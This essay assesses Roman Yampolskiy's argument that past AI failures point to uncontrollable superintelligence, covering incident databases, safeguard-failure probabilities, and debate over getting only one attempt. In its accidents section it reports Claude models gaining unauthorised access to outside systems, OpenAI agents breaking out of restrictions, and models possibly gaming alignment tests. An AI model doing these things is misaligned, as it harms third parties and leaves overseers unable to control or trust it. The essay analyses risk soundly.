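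The trend also depends on which systems one includes. The AIID's incident 3 covers the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after automated flight software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. McGregor notes that people disagree about how much technology or human factors were to blame, and many would not call that software AI. If it counts as AI, one of the deadliest incidents in the database is also one of the older ones. The crashes fall outside the narrower category that Trout and colleagues studied.

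According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory rates a growing share of its incidents as more severe. These ratings reflect how deceptive or disobedient the system was, not how much damage it did. In the earlier data from Shaffer Shane and colleagues, 516 of the 698 incidents had the minimum qualifying score of 5, one scored 8, and none scored 9.

MIT's tracker rates harm across ten types and might eventually show a trend. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated ten AIID incidents to provide a standard for judging the language models' ratings. The experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several models matched the experts' final, agreed ratings at least as closely as the experts had first matched each other, but that is a weak standard. The sample was also very small, and MIT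 plans a larger study before reclassifying the whole database.

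## The argument from past failures to superintelligence

Yampolskiy's warning about superintelligence joins a generalisation from past AI failures to a claim about computer security. He doesn't set it out formally in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X.
2. An AGI will have all the failures of narrow AIs, plus new ones.
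3. Failures will become more frequent and more severe in proportion to AI's capability.
4. Every security system eventually fails.
5. People will get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, and they will either succeed or fail completely.
6. The safety mechanisms for a superintelligence must therefore never fail.
7. No safety mechanism can meet that standard.

Only the first three of the argument's seven steps draw on the timeline. The poor evidence for a trend therefore weakens Yampolskiy's prediction of steadily worsening failures more than it weakens his warning about superintelligence.

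### The eight predictions

Yampolskiy uses the first step to make eight predictions. Three concern the joke-writing software, AI doctors and Mars explorer already mentioned. He also expects sarcasm detectors to confuse sarcastic and sincere statements, video description software to misunderstand film plots, hiring software to be systematically biased and so choose low performers, and sex robots to fail to satisfy their users or fail to stop at the right time. He adds that virtual worlds made by software "may not be compelling". The 2020 version in Mind Matters drops the prediction about sex robots and keeps the rest.

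Almost nothing could refute these predictions, because none includes a date or a failure rate. An AI doctor that misdiagnosed one patient in a million would confirm the medical prediction as fully as one that misdiagnosed half its patients. No outcome could refute the prediction about virtual worlds, because it uses the word "may".

The hiring prediction is the most specific, because it says bias will lead to worse hires. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". That fits the prediction of bias, but it doesn't show that the tool would have picked weaker employees. The Mars prediction has come fairly close to happening. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter did not fall into a crater, but it broke its rotor blades on landing in January 2024, probably because its navigation system could not find enough features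 to track on smooth sand.

Yampolskiy's list of recent advances also includes a plausible counterexample to the general rule, the program that learned to play perfect checkers. Its makers proved in 2007 that it could not lose. A bug or a hardware fault might still make it lose, but Yampolskiy does not count those as AI failures. The exception is small, because checkers has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, and nobody has a comparable proof for driving or medicine.

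The second step is doubtful as stated. Yampolskiy calls AGI a "superset" of all narrow AIs and infers that it will have a superset of their failures. But a system that can do everything the narrow ones do need not make all their mistakes. Siri misunderstood "call me an ambulance" because it lacked common sense, and a more general system would be less likely to make that error. Yampolskiy's prediction that combinations of abilities will cause failures is more plausible. For example, misreading an email is a much more serious mistake in a program that can send money than in one that only sorts mail.

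### Whether every safeguard eventually fails

Yampolskiy's "Fundamental Theorem of Security" states that every security system will eventually fail and that none is 100% secure. If a system has not failed yet, he writes, "just wait longer". His evidence is a long list of security failures, including picked locks, prison escapes, counterfeit money and hacked computers. He says that no safeguard in history has avoided eventual failure, which is surely too strong, since many locks have been thrown away without ever being picked. He offers no proof, and the 2019 version of the paper more accurately calls the claim a "Thesis".

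The claim also confuses possible failure with certain failure. If no system is 100% secure, then every system has some chance of failing, but that chance makes eventual failure certain only if it does not shrink too quickly over time.

Suppose a safeguard has a constant 0.1% chance of failing each day. Its chance of surviving 1,000 days is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of failing in that time. Over 10,000 days, the chance of failure is above 99.99%. Under these assumptions, Yampolskiy is right that the safeguard will eventually fail.

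Now suppose the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance that the safeguard never fails is:

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × … ≈ 0.81

The chance of failure over all time is therefore only about 19%, and more than half of that comes in the first year. In general, if the yearly chances are independent and all below 100%, eventual failure is certain only when their sum grows without limit. Here the sum never exceeds 20%. If the chance instead fell more slowly, from 10% in the first year to 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, always 10% divided by the number of years, the sum would grow without limit and failure would eventually be certain. It would still take more than 500 years for failure to become more likely than not.

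Aviation shows that real failure rates can fall a long way. McGregor cites an 81-fold drop in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, equivalent to halving the rate about every eight years. However, planes still crash, and the industry learned much of what it knows from earlier crashes.

Aviation safety also deals mostly with weather, wear and human error, whereas a capable AI might look for weaknesses in the safeguards. Yampolskiy describes AI safety as at least partly an adversarial field, like cryptography. If the adversary improves as fast as the defences, the yearly chance of failure may not fall. Growth in the number of systems could have the same effect. If the chance of failure per system halved each year while the number of systems doubled, the combined risk would stay close to 10% a year, and the chance of at least one failure in ten years would be about 64%.

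Even a 19% chance of failure would be intolerable if failure meant the death of everyone. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the expected loss would be roughly 1.5 billion lives. This argument suits Yampolskiy's purposes better than the "theorem" because it works even if failure isn't certain. But it depends on an estimate of the probability of failure, which can't be derived from the timeline or a list of picked locks.

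### Making a human being safe

Yampolskiy supports his pessimism by comparing AGI safety with what he calls the Safe Human Problem, which is how to guarantee that a particular person is safe. Thousands of years of education, law, punishment and religion have not solved it. People still lie, steal and kill, "usually in proportion to how much they can get away with", and the most powerful dictators commit genocide. He thinks society can at best keep such behaviour at a level it can survive.

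Yampolskiy presents the comparison between AGI safety and human safety as a reduction, a standard method in theoretical computer science. Reducing problem A to problem B means showing that any solution to B would also solve A. He proposes reducing AGI safety to human safety, which is the wrong direction for his argument. Under that reduction, a way to guarantee safe humans would also give us safe AGI, but the lack of one would not rule out safe AGI, since AGI safety might have a different solution. To show that AGI safety is at least as hard as human safety, he would have to show that a solution to AGI safety would also produce safe humans. He leaves a formal version of the reduction outside the paper's scope.

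The argument is more persuasive as an informal analogy. Many researchers hope to make AI safe by having it learn human values, but Yampolskiy points out that humans already have human values and are "anything but safe". This is a good reason to doubt that learning those values would be enough to make AI safe.

The analogy between people and AI is weaker as evidence that no safety method could work. Developers can copy an AI, test the copies thousands of times and change its code, whereas Yampolskiy concedes that redesigning a person through DNA is harder in practice. But society survives dangerous people largely because no one person is much more powerful than everyone else combined, and a superintelligence might be.

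### Capability as a limit on harm

Yampolskiy gives no units for capability or severity, so it is hard to say what "proportionate" means. A looser version of the claim is that a system's capability limits how much harm it can do. Recent assessments of Anthropic's models provide some evidence for this.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling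 out misalignment".

The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, the reasoning supports part of what Yampolskiy says. If the weakness of current models is the main thing preventing a catastrophe, that reassurance will not last as models become stronger, unless something else improves.

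Being able to do more damage doesn't mean that a system will cause harm in proportion to its capability. A pilot can do far more damage than a passenger, but pilots don't cause harm in proportion to their skill. The review also contains nothing about how often failures occur.

Evaluators are also finding it harder to determine the limits of what models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and it saw the model make poor choices on an open-ended research task. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's own best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning models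 scored too high for the tests to be informative.

By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models had posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

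### One attempt

Yampolskiy writes that a failure in ordinary security is usually partial and gives the defenders another chance, but that with AGI "you only have one chance to succeed". He calls the result "a binary option", in which people either have a safe and controlled superintelligence or they do not. He thinks normal software testing would not help, because releasing an almost-finished superintelligence to find its faults would itself be dangerous.

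This passage switches between AGI and superintelligence, but generality alone does not limit people to one attempt. The leading models of 2026 can write code, draft contracts and explain chemistry without being redesigned for each task. They are arguably closer to Yampolskiy's definition of AGI than to his definition of narrow AI, yet people have survived their failures and investigated them. The claim that people get only one attempt makes more sense for a system powerful enough to stop them from correcting it.

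His own conclusion also describes outcomes between success and failure. He says researchers might achieve a "probabilistically safe system", confinement could delay the worst problems, and an AI might turn out to be neutral towards humans by luck. The binary description fits the final result, in which humanity either keeps or loses the ability to recover, better than it fits the events leading up to that point.

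Supporters of gradual deployment hope to learn from those events. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would give people time to adapt, and that rapid learning and careful iteration were the best way to handle deployment. In 2025 it added that it now saw the arrival of AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a single discontinuous moment. If each system differs only a little from the one before it, the earlier system's failures are a reasonable guide to how the next might fail.

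Yudkowsky disputed this in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He accepted that researchers could make many attempts with weak systems, but argued that they would get only one "first critical try" with a system able to kill everyone. Nobody could safely check beforehand whether methods that worked on weak systems would still work on such a system. They might not, because a weak system has no realistic chance of taking over and so has less reason to try.

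The disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Yampolskiy concedes that people can test some safety mechanisms while AI is at about human level, with a person playing the AI. Anthropic relies heavily on experience with earlier models, but lists as a limitation of its risk report that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI that improves AI might cause a sudden jump.

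### Learning from accidents

Accidents in 2026 give some idea of how much developers learn in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

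Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. These failures were partial and survivable, and Anthropic could notify the people affected. But the January case went unnoticed for about seven months, and a system able to do irreversible damage might do it much faster.

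Learning also depends on diagnosing the cause correctly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming such incidents on the misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that the company could have handled the matter better. According to Cotra, when models do better on alignment tests after training, outsiders also find it hard to tell whether the training made them safer or taught them to game the tests.

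Yampolskiy doubts that accidents will change much. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said he had stopped collecting AI failures because there were too many. He compared accidents to vaccines, which make the body slightly ill but better able to cope with the real disease. After a small AI accident, he argued, people can say that almost everyone is still alive and that the technology can't be so bad, so research continues.

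The events of 2026 only partly support this. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety after the incidents, and that several researchers and industry leaders were calling for slower development. However, neither company stopped. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points out that OpenAI's agents had begun breaking out of their restrictions in May, but the company gave no public account, even a partial one, until the end of July.

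Other industries have sometimes reacted more strongly. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 caused no known immediate deaths, but it contributed to a collapse in American reactor construction that had already begun. Yampolskiy's 2016 paper notes that fear of chemical weapons, biological weapons and human cloning had at least temporarily reduced work on them. The vaccine comparison describes one possible reaction to an accident, but he has not shown that it is the usual one.

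### How Yampolskiy's position developed

The 2016 paper ends with a long argument that safe AGI is impossible. Yampolskiy argues that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, so nobody can program them into a machine. Even if they were fixed, nobody could verify that a self-modifying machine would keep them. It might discard its friendliness as a bias, much as some people brought up to serve God later lose their faith. He thinks a ban on AGI would fail because small teams will eventually be able to build it, and that artificially enhanced humans would be as dangerous as the machines. He recommends narrow AI, which he thinks could provide most of the benefits.

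The 2019 version cuts this long closing case, although its abstract keeps the original warning about superintelligence. The cut makes the article more cautious, but Yampolskiy had not changed his mind. In *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that nobody can predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. This would make such a system harder to supervise, but it wouldn't by itself make the outcome unpredictable. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves but can still be fairly sure who will win. Yampolskiy argues at length in his 2024 book that people cannot control advanced AI.

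Yampolskiy now puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 99.9%, according to the headline of a VladTV interview, *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy* (2026). The argument from past failures can't justify that number. If its seven steps were independent, each would have to be about 99.99% likely for all of them to hold with 99.9% probability, and several are much more doubtful than that. AI might wipe out humanity in other ways, but those would need separate arguments.

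Other researchers who take the danger seriously give lower figures. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects roughly even odds of an AI takeover if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Christiano thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, but his estimate, unlike the 2016 argument, depends on how people choose to develop AI.
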